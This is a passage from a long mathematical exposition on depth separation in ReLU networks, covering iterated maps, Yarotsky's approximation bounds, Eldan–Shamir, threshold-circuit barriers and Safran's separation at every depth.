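so each application of q doubles the angle, and q^k(x) = sin²(2^k θ). In terms of θ, the crossings of the level 1/2 are evenly spaced, π/2^(k+1) apart. But a short step dθ corresponds to a step of sin(2θ) dθ in x, which is much smaller near the ends. For q^10, neighbouring crossings are about 0.0015 apart near x = 1/2 and as little as 0.000005 apart near 0 and 1. A proof that gives every interval the area of the smallest one would get a bound that shrinks like 2^(−k).

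We can avoid this loss by restricting θ to the middle half of its range, from π/8 to 3π/8, which corresponds to x between about 0.15 and 0.85. There sin(2θ) is at least √2/2, so lengths in x are at least √2/2 times the corresponding lengths in θ. This half contains 2^(k−1) − 1 complete intervals between neighbouring crossings. On each interval, the area between the graph and the level 1/2 is 2^(−k−1) measured in θ, so it is at least (√2/2) · 2^(−k−1) measured in x.

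Let g be a function with crossing number c. It changes sides at most c − 1 times, so by the earlier argument about runs it is on the wrong side throughout at least 2^(k−2) − c of the complete intervals. If c is at most 2^(k−4), that is at least 3 · 2^(k−4) intervals, and the L1 error is at least

3 · 2^(k−4) · (√2/2) · 2^(−k−1) = 3√2/64 ≈ 0.066.

This bound does not depend on k, so the logistic map also leaves a constant L1 error. The remark in the notes is therefore right about the proof as written but wrong about the result.

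One extra application of q is enough to keep the constant 1/32 from the notes. A ReLU network with at most L layers and 2^L nodes has at most P = 2^(L²) pieces, so its crossing number is at most P + 1. When compared with q^(L²+3), the network is on the wrong side in at least 2P − (P + 1) = P − 1 intervals, each with area at least √2/(32P). The L1 error is therefore at least 0.041 for L ≥ 2. A deep network computes q^(L²+3) with L² + 3 quadratic gates, one per layer.

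The calculation also improves a result about polynomials. The function q^k is a polynomial of degree 2^k, and a polynomial of degree D crosses the level 1/2 at most D times. So every polynomial of degree below 2^(k−4) has L1 error at least 0.066 against q^k. Telgarsky proved a similar result in 2016, with a slightly higher limit on the degree, but only for the specially constructed distribution.

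## From triangle waves to squares, products and smooth functions

Depth helps with smooth functions too, not only with functions built by composition, such as the wave Δ^k. A weighted sum of the first few waves is almost exactly the parabola x². Squares can be combined to form products, and products to form polynomials, which approximate smooth functions. Yarotsky (2016), in *Error bounds for approximations with deep ReLU networks*, followed this route from the triangle map to functions with any number of inputs.

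### A parabola made of triangles

Divide [0,1] into 2^i equal cells and join the points of x² at the cell boundaries with straight lines. Call the resulting bent line hᵢ. On the cell from a to a + τ, its gap to the parabola is

hᵢ(x) − x² = (x − a)(a + τ − x).

The gap depends only on the position inside the cell, so it has the same shape in every cell, whether the parabola is steep or flat there. The gap is largest at the midpoint, where it equals τ²/4. With τ = 2^(−i), the uniform error is 4^(−i−1).

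Now halve every cell. The new line meets the parabola at the old midpoints, so it lies τ²/4 below the old line there, and the two lines agree at the old boundaries. Their difference is therefore a row of 2^i identical triangles of height 4^(−i−1), which is Δ^(i+1)(x)/4^(i+1). Since h₀(x) = x,

hᵢ(x) = x − Δ(x)/4 − Δ²(x)/16 − … − Δ^i(x)/4^i.

At x = 0.3, the first three waves have the values 0.6, 0.8 and 0.4. Subtracting the first two terms gives 0.3 − 0.15 − 0.05 = 0.10, and subtracting the third, 0.00625, gives 0.09375. The true value is 0.3² = 0.09.

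The network for Δ^10 computes Δ, Δ² and all the other earlier waves on the way, so there is no need for ten separate networks, which would take 165 nodes. Skip connections, which carry a value past the layers in between, can pass each wave to the output, so Telgarsky needs only 3i nodes in 2i layers for hᵢ. A network without skip connections also needs at most 3i nodes if it has one layer per copy of Δ, with two nodes in each layer to compute the next wave and another to carry the running total.

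With skip connections, i nodes are enough. On [0,1], each wave Δ^j equals 2Δ^(j−1) − 4r(Δ^(j−1) − 1/2), where r(z) is max(0, z), so it needs only one new ReLU and a weighted sum of values the network has already computed. Nineteen ReLUs therefore compute x² to within 10^(−12).

### How curvature limits a network with few pieces

On an interval of length ℓ, the best straight-line approximation to x² has a maximum error of ℓ²/8. This line is the chord, lowered by half its maximum height above the curve. A function with P affine pieces on [0,1] has at least one piece of length 1/P or more, so its uniform error is at least 1/(8P²). An error of 10^(−12) therefore requires at least 353,554 pieces. Each ReLU at most doubles the number of pieces, so 18 ReLUs produce at most 262,144, however they are connected. The network with 19 ReLUs is therefore the smallest that can achieve this error.

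A single hidden layer gains only one piece per node, so it needs at least 353,553 nodes. Networks of intermediate depth can divide each cell into w parts per layer instead of two. Because the hump is symmetric and the same in every cell, the w nodes that fold the input into a zigzag also supply the correction to the running total. With one more node to carry that total, l layers produce w^l pieces. The table lists the resulting node counts for an error of 10^(−12) without skip connections, next to the minimum implied by the piece count.

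| Hidden layers | Nodes that suffice | Nodes required, at least |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500,000 | 353,553 |
| 2 | 1,417 | 1,188 |
| 5 | 74 | 60 |
| 10 | 49 | 27 |
| 19 | 56 | 19 |

As with the wave Δ^20, most of the saving comes from the second layer.

Telgarsky gives a lower bound for the average squared error as well. On an interval of length ℓ, the integral of the squared gap between x² and the best line is ℓ⁵/180. Pieces shorter than 1/(2P) cover at most half of [0,1]. Every other piece contributes at least its own length divided by 2,880P⁴, which adds up to at least 1/(5,760P⁴). A network with N nodes in L layers has at most (2N/L)^L pieces, so

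∫₀¹ (f(x) − x²)² dx ≥ 1/(5760(2N/L)^(4L)).

(Pieces of equal length are the best case for the network, and using that fact replaces 5,760 with 180.)

This is a weaker kind of bound than the constant error for Δ^k, because two ReLUs are enough to approximate x² to within 1/16. Depth therefore helps with the parabola only when the required accuracy is high.

The argument needs curvature and nothing else about x². Yarotsky proved that if a function has continuous second derivatives and is not simply a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant, a network with l hidden layers needs at least c·ε^(−1/(2l)) nodes for uniform error ε, where c depends on the function and on l. With several inputs, the proof picks a line segment along which the function curves and counts pieces there. (Yarotsky counts the input and output as layers, so the exponent in the paper has L − 2 in place of l.)

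### Products and polynomials

Multiplication reduces to squaring through the identity

xy = ((x + y)² − x² − y²)/2.

Since x + y can be as large as 2 and hₖ approximates the square only on [0,1], the network halves the inputs and computes

2[hₖ((x + y)/2) − hₖ(x/2) − hₖ(y/2)].

The error is at most 4^(−k). With k = 3, x = 0.3 and y = 0.4, the three values of h₃ are 0.125, 0.025 and 0.04375, and the result is 0.1125 instead of 0.12. With k = 10, about 90 nodes multiply any two numbers in [0,1] with an error below one in a million. (The general formula in Yarotsky's paper, for inputs up to size M, has the factor M²/8 where it should have 2M².)

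If y is 0, the first two values of hₖ cancel and the output is exactly 0. Telgarsky halves only the sum and claims the same property, but that version gives Δ^k(x)/(2·4^k) at y = 0, which is tiny but not always zero. In the construction for smooth functions, the exact zero keeps thousands of distant terms from adding small errors.

To multiply more numbers, the network multiplies the running product by one new factor at a time. Every factor is at most 1, so an earlier error does not grow in later steps. If the network clips each result to [0,1], the total error for q factors is at most (q − 1)·4^(−k). A polynomial is a weighted sum of such products, so for a fixed polynomial the number of nodes grows in proportion to log(1/ε).

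### Smooth functions

Let s be a whole number and consider functions on the d-dimensional unit cube whose partial derivatives up to order s are all between −1 and 1. Yarotsky approximates any such function f in four steps.

1. Place a grid with spacing 1/G over the cube.
2. At each grid point, take the Taylor polynomial of f of degree s − 1, which matches the value of f and its derivatives below order s. At distance up to 1/G, its error is at most a constant times G^(−s).
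3. Multiply each polynomial by a bump that is zero away from its grid point. The bumps add up to exactly 1 everywhere, so the sum of these products passes smoothly from one Taylor polynomial to the next.
4. Replace every multiplication with the network for products.

An error of ε needs G of order ε^(−1/s). There are (G + 1)^d grid points, and the multiplications at each take on the order of log(1/ε) nodes. So a network with depth of order log(1/ε) and a total of order

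ε^(−d/s) log(1/ε)

nodes and weights is enough. Only the output weights depend on f. At any input, at most 2^d bumps are nonzero, and thanks to the exact zeros only those terms contribute errors.

Because the exponent is d/s, the required size grows faster in higher dimensions and more slowly for smoother functions. With ten inputs, each additional decimal digit of accuracy multiplies the size by about 100,000 when s = 2 and by about 10 when s = 10. Telgarsky proves a version of the theorem in the notes and says that its size is worse than Yarotsky's, but for fixed d and s the bound printed there grows at the same rate.

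Together with the lower bound for curved functions, this implies that the deep network is smaller than every network with l hidden layers, for small enough ε, if d/s < 1/(2l). For one hidden layer, this condition requires f to have more than two derivatives when there is one input and more than twenty when there are ten. For less smooth functions, the theorems do not settle which network is smaller, because the lower bound uses f only along a single line and so does not reflect how the required size grows with the number of inputs.

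Yarotsky's rate is optimal up to logarithmic factors if the network's depth grows no faster than a power of log(1/ε) and the same connections must be used for every f in the class. Yarotsky credits Telgarsky with suggesting this bound.

### Other targets and other nodes

Liang and Srikant (2016), in *Why Deep Neural Networks for Function Approximation?*, approximated x² using the binary digits of x. Their networks mix ReLUs with threshold nodes, which extract the first n digits one by one. Multiplying a digit b by a number t between 0 and 2 takes a single ReLU, because bt = max(0, t − 2(1 − b)). If x̃ is x truncated to its first n digits bⱼ, then x̃² is the sum of the products bⱼ · x̃/2^j, which another layer of ReLUs can compute. The result differs from x² by at most 2^(1−n).

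Liang and Srikant approximate smooth functions with only about log²(1/ε) ReLUs, far fewer than Yarotsky uses, but they assume far more about the target. Its nth derivative must be at most n! for every n up to about log₂(1/ε), so the condition becomes stricter as the required accuracy rises. The function 1/(1 + x) satisfies it at every accuracy. Yarotsky showed that such a rate is impossible in general for functions with a fixed number of derivatives. For every d and s, some function in the class needs on the order of ε^(−d/(9s)) nodes at arbitrarily small ε, even if the network's connections are chosen for that function.

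*Depth-Width Tradeoffs in Approximating Natural Functions with Neural Networks* (Safran and Shamir, 2017) also covers smooth curved functions. To approximate them to accuracy ε, a network of fixed depth needs a size that grows as a power of 1/ε, while a power of log(1/ε) is enough if the depth may grow. The paper also covers indicators of balls and ellipses, which are hard to approximate because of the number of inputs. When Safran and Shamir trained networks, extra depth helped more than extra width.

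Rolnick and Tegmark (2017), in *The Power of Deeper Networks for Expressing Natural Functions*, studied how networks whose nodes have a smooth response σ approximate polynomials of many variables. When δ is small, σ(δx) + σ(−δx) − 2σ(0) is close to σ″(0)δ²x². Dividing by σ″(0)δ² gives an approximation to x² whose error shrinks with δ. The number of nodes stays the same, but the output weights grow like 1/δ². A fixed number of piecewise linear nodes cannot reduce the error indefinitely in this way, because a closer fit to a curve always takes more pieces.

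Rolnick and Tegmark give node counts that do not depend on the error ε. To approximate the product of n inputs arbitrarily well, a network with one hidden layer needs exactly 2^n nodes, while a deep network needs at most 4n. For twenty inputs, that is 1,048,576 nodes compared with at most 80. For k hidden layers, they construct a network with about n^((k−1)/k)·2^(n^(1/k)) nodes and conjecture that this is close to the fewest possible. The gap is smaller for powers of one variable. For example, x^1000 needs 1,001 nodes with one hidden layer and at most 70 in a deep network.

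| | Target | Deep network | Shallow network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yarotsky | s bounded derivatives, d inputs | ε^(−d/s) log(1/ε) | at least ε^(−1/(2l)) with l hidden layers, if curved |
| Liang and Srikant | nth derivative at most n!, one input | log²(1/ε) | a power of 1/ε, if strongly convex |
| Rolnick and Tegmark | product of n inputs, smooth nodes | 4n | 2^n |

### Rational functions as a closer match

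These constructions for smooth functions all use polynomials as an intermediate step, but polynomials are bad at approximating even a single corner, which a ReLU network can represent exactly. Sergei Bernstein showed in the early twentieth century that the best polynomial of degree n approximates |x| on [−1, 1] with a maximum error of about 0.28/n. Since max(0, x) = (x + |x|)/2, approximating one ReLU to within 10^(−6) on this interval takes a polynomial of degree about 140,000.

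Ratios of polynomials, called rational functions, do much better. In 1964 Donald Newman constructed rational functions of degree n that approximate |x| to within 3e^(−√n), so degree 203 is enough for the same ReLU. In *Neural Networks and Rational Functions* (2017), Telgarsky used this to show that ReLU networks and rational functions approximate each other efficiently. For a fixed network with bounded weights, replacing every ReLU with a rational function gives a rational function whose degree grows like a power of log(1/ε). Degrees multiply under composition, so the power rises with the number of layers. Conversely, a ReLU network whose size is a power of log(1/ε) approximates a given rational function, as long as the denominator stays away from zero, and it computes the division using approximate products.

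### Rates that improve with each layer

Barron's theorem for one hidden layer weights each wave in a function's Fourier transform by its frequency ‖w‖, because a wave with a higher frequency has more bends. A network with D hidden layers can approximate the same wave with only about ‖w‖^(1/D) nodes per layer, because it can fold the input first. At a frequency of 1,000,000, this is about 1,000 nodes per layer with two hidden layers and 100 with three.

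Guy Bresler and Dheeraj Nagaraj turned this saving into a theorem in *Sharp Representation Theorems for ReLU Networks with Precise Dependence on Depth* (2020). For networks with D layers, their condition on the Fourier transform contains ‖w‖^(1/D) in place of ‖w‖, so it admits rougher functions as D grows. Such networks with N nodes approximate the functions that meet this condition with squared error of order 1/N, whatever the number of inputs. They also proved that this rate is the best possible up to constants and that networks with fewer layers do strictly worse on the same class, by a power of N rather than exponentially. So depth helps even when the number of layers is fixed, which Yarotsky's upper bound does not show because it uses networks whose depth grows.

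### Faster rates and the bits they need

Yarotsky's network uses about ε^(−d/s) weights. No network can use fewer if its weights must change continuously with the target function. Without that restriction, Yarotsky could rule out only networks with fewer than about ε^(−d/(2s)) weights, the square root of the earlier number.

Networks can come close to that square root. *Error bounds for deep ReLU networks using the Kolmogorov–Arnold superposition theorem* (2019) describes Yarotsky's 2018 theorem that a network of size W, with depth also of order W, can approximate a continuous function of d inputs with error of order ω(W^(−2/d)), where ω(t) is the most the function can change over a distance t. For functions with Lipschitz constant 1, the error is of order W^(−2/d), compared with W^(−1/d) at best when the weights must vary continuously with the function.

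The survey by Jiao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Error Analysis of Deep Learning*, gives the current form of the result for smoother functions. For any whole numbers J and I, a network of width about J log J and depth about I log I can approximate such a function with uniform error of order (JI)^(−2β/d), where d is the input dimension and β measures smoothness and need not be a whole number. For β up to 1, matching lower bounds show that a slightly sharper version, with an extra logarithmic factor, is optimal in width and in depth separately.

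But the constants are large. For a function of one input with Lipschitz constant 1, the theorem with J = 1 guarantees an error of 10^(−6) from a network 342 nodes wide and more than 1.4 million layers deep. A single hidden layer of a million ReLUs achieves the same error by joining points on the graph with line segments. With ten inputs, the smallest width the theorem allows is over 67 million. The rate describes the limit as ε goes to zero, so it gives little guidance about networks of practical size.

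The fast rates also need very precise weights, as a short count shows. Take h slightly larger than ε and fill [0,1] with triangles of height h and base 2h, each pointing either up or down. The resulting functions have slopes of 1 and −1, and there are about 2^(1/(2ε)) of them. Two different ones are more than 2ε apart at some tip, so no single network is within ε of both. A network with fixed connections and W weights of B bits each can take at most 2^(WB) forms, and hence

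WB ≥ 1/(2ε), approximately.

For ε = 10^(−6), the weights must hold about 500,000 bits in total. If the number of weights is of order ε^(−1/2), say 1,000, each needs about 500 bits. With 32-bit weights, no fixed network with fewer than about 15,600 weights can approximate all these functions, whatever its depth.

The constructions that achieve the fast rates pack many binary digits describing the target into one weight. The layers then extract the digits in succession, much as iterating Δ extracts the digits of its input. Jiao and colleagues call this technique bit extraction. Two almost identical targets can then have very different weights, so the lower bound for weights that depend continuously on the target does not apply.

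Connections can also store information. Yarotsky approximated functions of one input with Lipschitz constant 1 to within ε, using a network with four hidden layers and on the order of 1/(ε log(1/ε)) connections and nodes, arranged to suit each function. The network contains a small set of zigzag patterns, and its connections determine which pattern fills in the detail on each short interval. A connection that can lead to any of U nodes carries about log₂ U bits, which explains the log(1/ε) factor in the denominator.

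## Separating networks of fixed depth in many dimensions

With one input, adding a layer to a network of fixed depth can reduce the width it needs only to some root of the original width. Telgarsky's waves therefore could not be used to settle whether one more layer can save exponentially many nodes. With many inputs, the question becomes how the necessary width grows with the number of inputs, d. Eldan and Shamir (2015) proved in *The Power of Depth for Feedforward Neural Networks* that a second hidden layer can reduce this width from exponential to polynomial in d.

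Their theorem provides positive constants c and C. For every d > C, there is a probability distribution on inputs and a function g, with values between −2 and 2, such that:

- a network with two hidden layers computes g, and its width is at most a constant times d^(19/4);
- every network with one hidden layer of at most c·e^(cd) nodes has an expected squared error of at least c against g.

For ReLUs, the Lipschitz constant of g grows only polynomially in d, while the slope of Δ^k is 2^k. The shallow network's weights can be arbitrarily large, and each node can even have its own activation function, chosen with knowledge of the target. But the theorem does not give values for c and C, so it doesn't provide a node count for any particular d.

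Parity, the standard hard function for Boolean circuits, would not work as a target. Eldan and Shamir point out that one hidden layer can compute it with about one threshold per input. For example, if s is the number of 1s among three bits, then 1[s ≥ 1] − 1[s ≥ 2] + 1[s ≥ 3] is 1 when s is odd and 0 when s is even.

### Why one hidden layer fails

The output of a node σ(w·x + b) changes only as x moves along the direction of w. A network with one hidden layer of m nodes is therefore a sum

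f₁(v₁·x) + … + fₘ(vₘ·x),

where each vᵢ is a direction and each fᵢ is a function of one number. With one input there is only one direction, so such sums can follow any bent line. Eldan and Shamir chose a target that varies equally in all directions, because it depends only on the length ‖x‖.

The construction divides the region between radii α√d and 2α√d, where α is a large constant, into thin shells. The number of shells is a constant times d². The target is +1 on some shells and −1 on others, and 0 on any shell where the probability density comes too close to zero. This function jumps between shells, so g is a continuous approximation to it.

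The proof compares the Fourier transforms of the network and the target. A function that depends only on v·x is a superposition of waves that all run in the direction v, so its transform is zero except on the line through the origin in that direction. The network's transform is zero except on m such lines.

The choice of distribution turns this into a bound on the error. Let B be the ball of volume 1 centred at the origin, let R be its radius and let φ be the Fourier transform of its indicator. The inputs have probability density φ². For a network f, the expected squared error is then

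∫ (f − g)²φ² dx = ∫ (fφ − gφ)² dx,

which is also the squared distance between the transforms of fφ and gφ. Multiplying f by φ blurs its transform, because it spreads every point on the m lines into a copy of B. The lines become tubes of radius R, and the transform of fφ is zero outside them. This holds for any weights and almost any activation functions.

In high dimensions, each tube covers very little of the sphere of radius 2R. It covers the points within 30 degrees of its central line, which make up a third of the circle in two dimensions, 13% of the sphere in three, and about one part in 2.5 million with 20 inputs. The share is smaller on larger spheres. A network therefore needs exponentially many nodes before its tubes cover a substantial part of the sphere.

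So the target is hard if a good part of the transform of gφ lies beyond radius 2R. A thin shell has sharp edges, which take high frequencies to produce. Eldan and Shamir show that at least a quarter of the total squared size of each shell's transform lies beyond 2R. The contributions of different shells could still cancel, so Eldan and Shamir choose the sign of each shell at random. The cross terms then average to zero, as they did in Maurey's lemma, and the average total beyond 2R is the sum of the separate contributions. At least one choice of signs gives a total at least as large as this average, although the proof does not construct it.

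Because the target is radial, its transform spreads evenly over all directions. The tubes can match only a tiny share of the part beyond 2R, and the rest remains as error.

### Why two hidden layers succeed

The squared length of x is x₁² + … + x_d², and each term depends on a single coordinate. The first hidden layer approximates the d squares with thresholds or ReLUs, as it could any function of one number. The second hidden layer receives their sum t and applies another function of one number, which maps t to the target's value at radius √t.

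For the input (3, 4), the squares sum to t = 9 + 16 = 25. To recognize a shell between radii 4.9 and 5.1, the second layer needs a bump that is 1 for t between 24.01 and 26.01.

The width depends on how accurate the squares must be. The continuous version of the target has a slope of order d² as a function of the radius. Since the radius is at least of order √d, the slope as a function of t is of order d^(3/2). To keep the final error below a constant, the network must compute t to within order d^(−3/2), and so each square to within order d^(−5/2). This takes order d^(7/2) nodes per coordinate on a uniform grid, or d^(9/2) altogether. Eldan and Shamir use a slightly looser estimate of the slope, so their exponent is 19/4.

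ReLUs do better than this, because the error of a piecewise linear approximation to a parabola is proportional to the square of the spacing between breakpoints. Order d^(7/4) nodes per coordinate are therefore enough, or order d^(11/4) in total.

### Balls, spheres and bounded inputs

Eldan and Shamir's distribution has a heavy tail. The probability that an input is longer than ρ falls only like √d/ρ, so the mean squared length is infinite. Later researchers looked for simpler targets and for distributions on a bounded region.

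Safran and Shamir's 2017 paper covers a simpler target, the indicator of a ball. Its hardness follows from Eldan and Shamir's theorem. A shell is the difference of two balls, so the target with signed shells is, up to a constant, a weighted sum of about d² ball indicators, with weights between −2 and 2. If a network with one hidden layer of w nodes could approximate each indicator with L2 error η, then the weighted sum of these networks would approximate the whole target with error of order d²η, using order d²w nodes. The theorem rules this out for small η unless w is exponential in d, so at least one of the ball indicators is hard to approximate with one hidden layer.

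The reduction keeps the heavy-tailed distribution and puts no limit on the weights. However, it weakens the result by ruling out only a squared error of order 1/d⁴, rather than a constant one.

In 2017 Amit Daniely separated the same two depths with spherical harmonics, the analogue of Fourier waves on a sphere. According to *Every Layer Counts*, the inputs in that result lie on a product of spheres, which is bounded, but the result only covers shallow networks whose weights are at most exponentially large. In 2025 Itay Safran, Daniel Reichman and Paul Valiant proved a separation on the unit ball in which neither the Lipschitz constant of the target nor the required accuracy depends on d. This result also requires the weights to be at most exponentially large.

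| Separation of one hidden layer from two | Inputs | Weights of the shallow network |
|---|---|---|
| Eldan and Shamir | unbounded, with a heavy tail | unrestricted |
| Ball indicators, by the reduction | the same | unrestricted |
| Daniely | product of spheres | at most exponential |
| Safran, Reichman and Valiant | unit ball | at most exponential |

The input distribution matters a great deal. Daniel Hsu and colleagues proved in 2021 that if the inputs are uniform on [−1, 1]^d, a network with one hidden layer of width polynomial in d can approximate any function whose Lipschitz constant does not grow with d, to any fixed accuracy.

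All these lower bounds use the fact that a network with one hidden layer computes a sum of functions that each depend on a single direction. A network with a second hidden layer no longer has this form, so the tube argument fails. For ten years after Eldan and Shamir's result, nobody had proved an exponential separation between two fixed depths when the shallower network had more than one hidden layer.

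### The threshold-circuit barrier

This is partly because of a connection to an old problem about threshold circuits, which are networks of threshold gates whose inputs and output are bits. A circuit's depth includes the output gate, so a circuit of depth 2 has one hidden layer.

Lower bounds for these circuits are weak. In 1993 András Hajnal and colleagues separated depth 3 from depth 2, but only for depth-2 circuits with polynomially bounded weights. Their function takes two bit strings and computes whether both have a 1 in an odd number of positions. The separation is still open without the limit on the weights, and so is any separation of a larger fixed depth from depth 3.

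Networks of depth 4 or more present a further difficulty. In 1997 Alexander Razborov and Steven Rudich showed that most known techniques for circuit lower bounds belong to a broad class they called natural proofs. A natural proof identifies an efficiently testable property that most functions have but no function with a small circuit has. Testing for this property would distinguish the functions that small circuits compute from random functions. No efficient test can distinguish pseudorandom functions from random ones, so no such proof exists if small circuits can compute pseudorandom functions. Threshold circuits of depth 4 can compute functions that cryptographers believe to be pseudorandom.

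In 2020 Gal Vardi and Ohad Shamir connected ReLU networks to these problems. They considered targets and input distributions that satisfy certain regularity conditions, including that nearly all inputs lie within a distance of the origin polynomial in d. If, for some k ≥ 4, such a target separates ReLU networks of some larger fixed depth from those of depth k by an exponential gap, then threshold circuits of some larger fixed depth can be separated from those of depth k − 2. In the table, depth again includes the output layer.

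| Depth of the shallower ReLU network | What a well-behaved separation would imply |
|---|---|
| 4 | a separation from threshold circuits of depth 2 with unrestricted weights |
| 5 | a separation from threshold circuits of depth 3 |
| 6 or more | a separation from depth 4 or more, beyond the reach of natural proofs |

The regularity conditions matter because they allow the inputs to be rounded with little effect on the target. Suppose each input coordinate lies between −R and R, and the target has Lipschitz constant L. Rounding each coordinate to within ε/(L√d) changes the target by at most ε and leaves about log₂(RL√d/ε) bits per coordinate. With d = R = L = 100 and ε = 0.01, that is 24 bits per coordinate. Such a target is therefore close to a function of a moderate number of bits, which is the kind of function a threshold circuit computes.

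The circuit problems were still open in November 2026. *New Gate, Weight and Wire Complexity Bounds for Sigmoid Neural Networks* (2026) gives the best lower bounds for explicit functions of n bits. At depth 2 with unrestricted weights, the bound is about n^2.5. At depth 3, no superpolynomial bound is known, even for circuits with polynomially bounded integer weights. The best bound on the number of gates at this depth is still about n^1.5, which Daniel Kane and Ryan Williams proved in 2016.

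The same paper shows that the n^1.5 bound also holds for depth-3 networks of sigmoid nodes, which have real-valued outputs, provided that the weights are polynomial and the network's outputs for the two answers differ by at least an inverse polynomial. Kane and Williams's proof fixes most of the input bits at random, which makes many threshold gates constant. A sigmoid node in the same position still varies a little, so the new proof replaces it with a low-degree polynomial instead of a constant.

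On November 23, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof that polynomial-size arithmetic circuits cannot compute the permanent of a matrix, which settled a conjecture Leslie Valiant made in the 1970s. Aaronson (2026) describes both results in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*. However, arithmetic circuits add and multiply numbers, and the proofs do not bound the size of threshold circuits, so Vardi and Shamir's barrier remains.

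### A separation at every depth

In August 2026 Itay Safran proved in *Every Layer Counts* that each additional layer can save exponentially many nodes. The target functions do not satisfy one of Vardi and Shamir's conditions, so the proof does not require solving the circuit problems first.

For every d ≥ 2 and k ≥ 2, there is a continuous, piecewise linear target with values in [0,1] and a probability distribution on its inputs such that:

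- a ReLU network of depth k + 1, which has k hidden layers, computes the target everywhere, and its width is at most a constant times d⁴;
- every ReLU network of depth k with width at most 2^d/(2d(k − 1)) has an expected squared error of at least 1/24.

The constant in the first part does not depend on d or k, and the second part allows arbitrary weights. For comparison, always guessing 1/2 gives an expected squared error of 1/12.

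The constants in the proof give the deep network a width of about 11d⁴. For k = 2, the width that the theorem rules out for the shallow network first exceeds that width at d = 29. At d = 40, a single hidden layer of 13.7 billion nodes is not enough, while two hidden layers of at most about 29 million nodes compute the target exactly.

The case k = 2 also covers a combination missing from the earlier results, a bounded set of inputs with unrestricted weights. Under Eldan and Shamir's full distribution, a ReLU network whose output keeps growing in some range of directions has infinite squared error. Cutting off the distribution's tail would not have been enough to cover bounded inputs, because their proof does not rule out that such a network approximates the target well on the inputs that remain.

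### How to make 2^d copies

The construction starts with the function h₀(x) = max(0, 1 − |x₁|) on the cube (−1, 1)^d, which is a single triangle in the first coordinate and constant in the others. A network with no hidden layer computes an affine function of the inputs, and every such function has a squared error of at least 1/12 against h₀.

Each later target contains 2^d small copies of the one before. The copies sit in tiny cubes, one near each corner of the cube with coordinates ±1/2. One hidden layer computes a map S that enlarges every tiny cube to the full cube [−1, 1]^d. If q is the centre of a tiny cube and r is half its side, then

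S(q + ru) = u for every u in [−1, 1]^d.

So if h is the previous target, the composition h(S(x)) is an exact copy of h in each tiny cube.

If the centres were exactly at the corners, S would be easy to compute. Let τ round each coordinate to the nearer of −1/2 and 1/2, with a ramp in between to keep it continuous. This takes two ReLUs per coordinate. Near a corner s, the input is x = s + ru and τ(x) = s, so (x − τ(x))/r = u.

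But this version does not produce a hard target. The first coordinate of S(x) would depend only on x₁, so h₀(S(x)) would be a row of three narrow triangles in x₁. One hidden layer with a few nodes could compute it for any d. Because the cubes are aligned, the hyperplane x₁ = 1/2 passes through half of them, so a single node can create a bend in 2^(d−1) copies at once.

Safran therefore moves each centre slightly, from s to s + e(s), so that no hyperplane meets more than d of the tiny cubes. This is the smallest possible number, because some hyperplane passes through any d given points. The map becomes

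S(x) = (x − e(x) − τ(x))/r,

where e(x) stays equal to e(s) throughout the tiny cube near s. Subtracting e undoes the move, and the rest works as before.

The shifts must be irregular enough to break up the alignment but simple enough for one hidden layer to compute. They are combinations of parities. For a set A of coordinates, the parity χ(s) is +1 if an even number of the coordinates of s in A are negative, and −1 if the number is odd. A zigzag function applied to the sum of the coordinates in A computes this parity with 2d ReLUs, and its flat sections keep the output constant near each corner.

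Safran shows that a random choice of about d³ sets makes the sign vectors of any d + 1 corners linearly independent. Each coordinate of e(s) is then a weighted sum of the signs, with small weights chosen so that no d + 1 centres lie on a common hyperplane. Each set uses 2d nodes, so the width is of order d⁴.

The cubes also have to be extremely small, because a hyperplane that just misses a centre may still pass through the cube around it. The d × d determinant formed from d + 1 centres is zero exactly when they lie on a common hyperplane. The coordinates of the centres are multiples of a number of size 2^(−O(d²)), so if the determinant is nonzero, its absolute value is at least 2^(−O(d³)). Safran takes r = 2^(−C₀d³) for a constant C₀, which is small enough to prevent any hyperplane from meeting d + 1 cubes.

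### Removing one layer at a time

The lower bound is an induction on the number of copying steps. Let hⱼ be the target after j steps, and let the inputs be uniform on the smallest cubes, those that contain copies of h₀. Safran proves that every network with j hidden layers of width at most w, where wd ≤ 2^d, has squared error at least

(1/12)(1 − wd/2^d)^j

against hⱼ. For j = 0 this is the bound of 1/12 for straight-line functions.

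The induction step starts with the first hidden layer of a network with j hidden layers. Each of the layer's w nodes switches between on and off along one hyperplane, and each hyperplane meets at most d of the 2^d outer cubes. At least 2^d − wd outer cubes therefore meet none of the hyperplanes. Within such a cube, each first-layer node is either on everywhere or off everywhere, so the layer computes an affine function of the inputs. The weighted sum at the start of the next layer can absorb this function.

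On this cube, the network therefore acts like one with only j − 1 hidden layers. The target there is a copy of hⱼ₋₁, so the squared error on the cube is at least (1/12)(1 − wd/2^d)^(j−1). Multiplying by the share of such cubes, which is at least 1 − wd/2^d, gives the bound for j.

A network of depth k has k − 1 hidden layers, and the theorem compares it with hₖ₋₁. If w is at most 2^d/(2d(k − 1)), then wd/2^d is at most 1/(2(k − 1)). The factor (1 − wd/2^d)^(k−1) is therefore at least 1/2, which gives the constant 1/24.

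For d = 20 and k = 3, the width limit is 13,107 nodes. There are 1,048,576 outer cubes, and the first layer's hyperplanes meet at most a quarter of them. In each remaining outer cube, the second layer can bend the output in at most a quarter of the inner cubes. The network is therefore affine on at least 9/16 of the smallest cubes, and its squared error is at least 9/16 × 1/12, or about 0.047.

The deep network has k hidden layers, one for each of the k − 1 copying steps and one for h₀. The last hidden layer has only three nodes.

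### Copying and folding

Composition with the triangle map also makes copies, but in one dimension a layer cannot make many more copies than it has nodes. In d dimensions, the d hyperplanes xᵢ = 0 divide space into 2^d parts, so a layer of polynomial width can make exponentially many copies. The shifts prevent the shallow network from using the same node for many of them.

The lower bounds also work differently. Telgarsky counts the oscillations that a network's layers can produce together, and the target needs many more layers to exceed that count by an exponential factor. Safran's proof removes a single layer, which reduces the problem to the same one with one fewer layer, so a difference of one layer is enough.

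An advantage of folding is that the L1 bound holds for uniformly distributed inputs, because the triangles of Δ^k fill [0,1]. Safran's copies lie far apart relative to their size, which is why they need no mirroring, and the distribution assigns no probability to the space between them. Before any rescaling, the smallest cubes occupy a fraction (2r)^(d(k−1)) of the cube (−1, 1)^d. If the inputs were uniform on the whole cube, the errors identified in the proof would contribute almost nothing to the average, as with the triangle waves squeezed into a short interval.

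### An exponential scale

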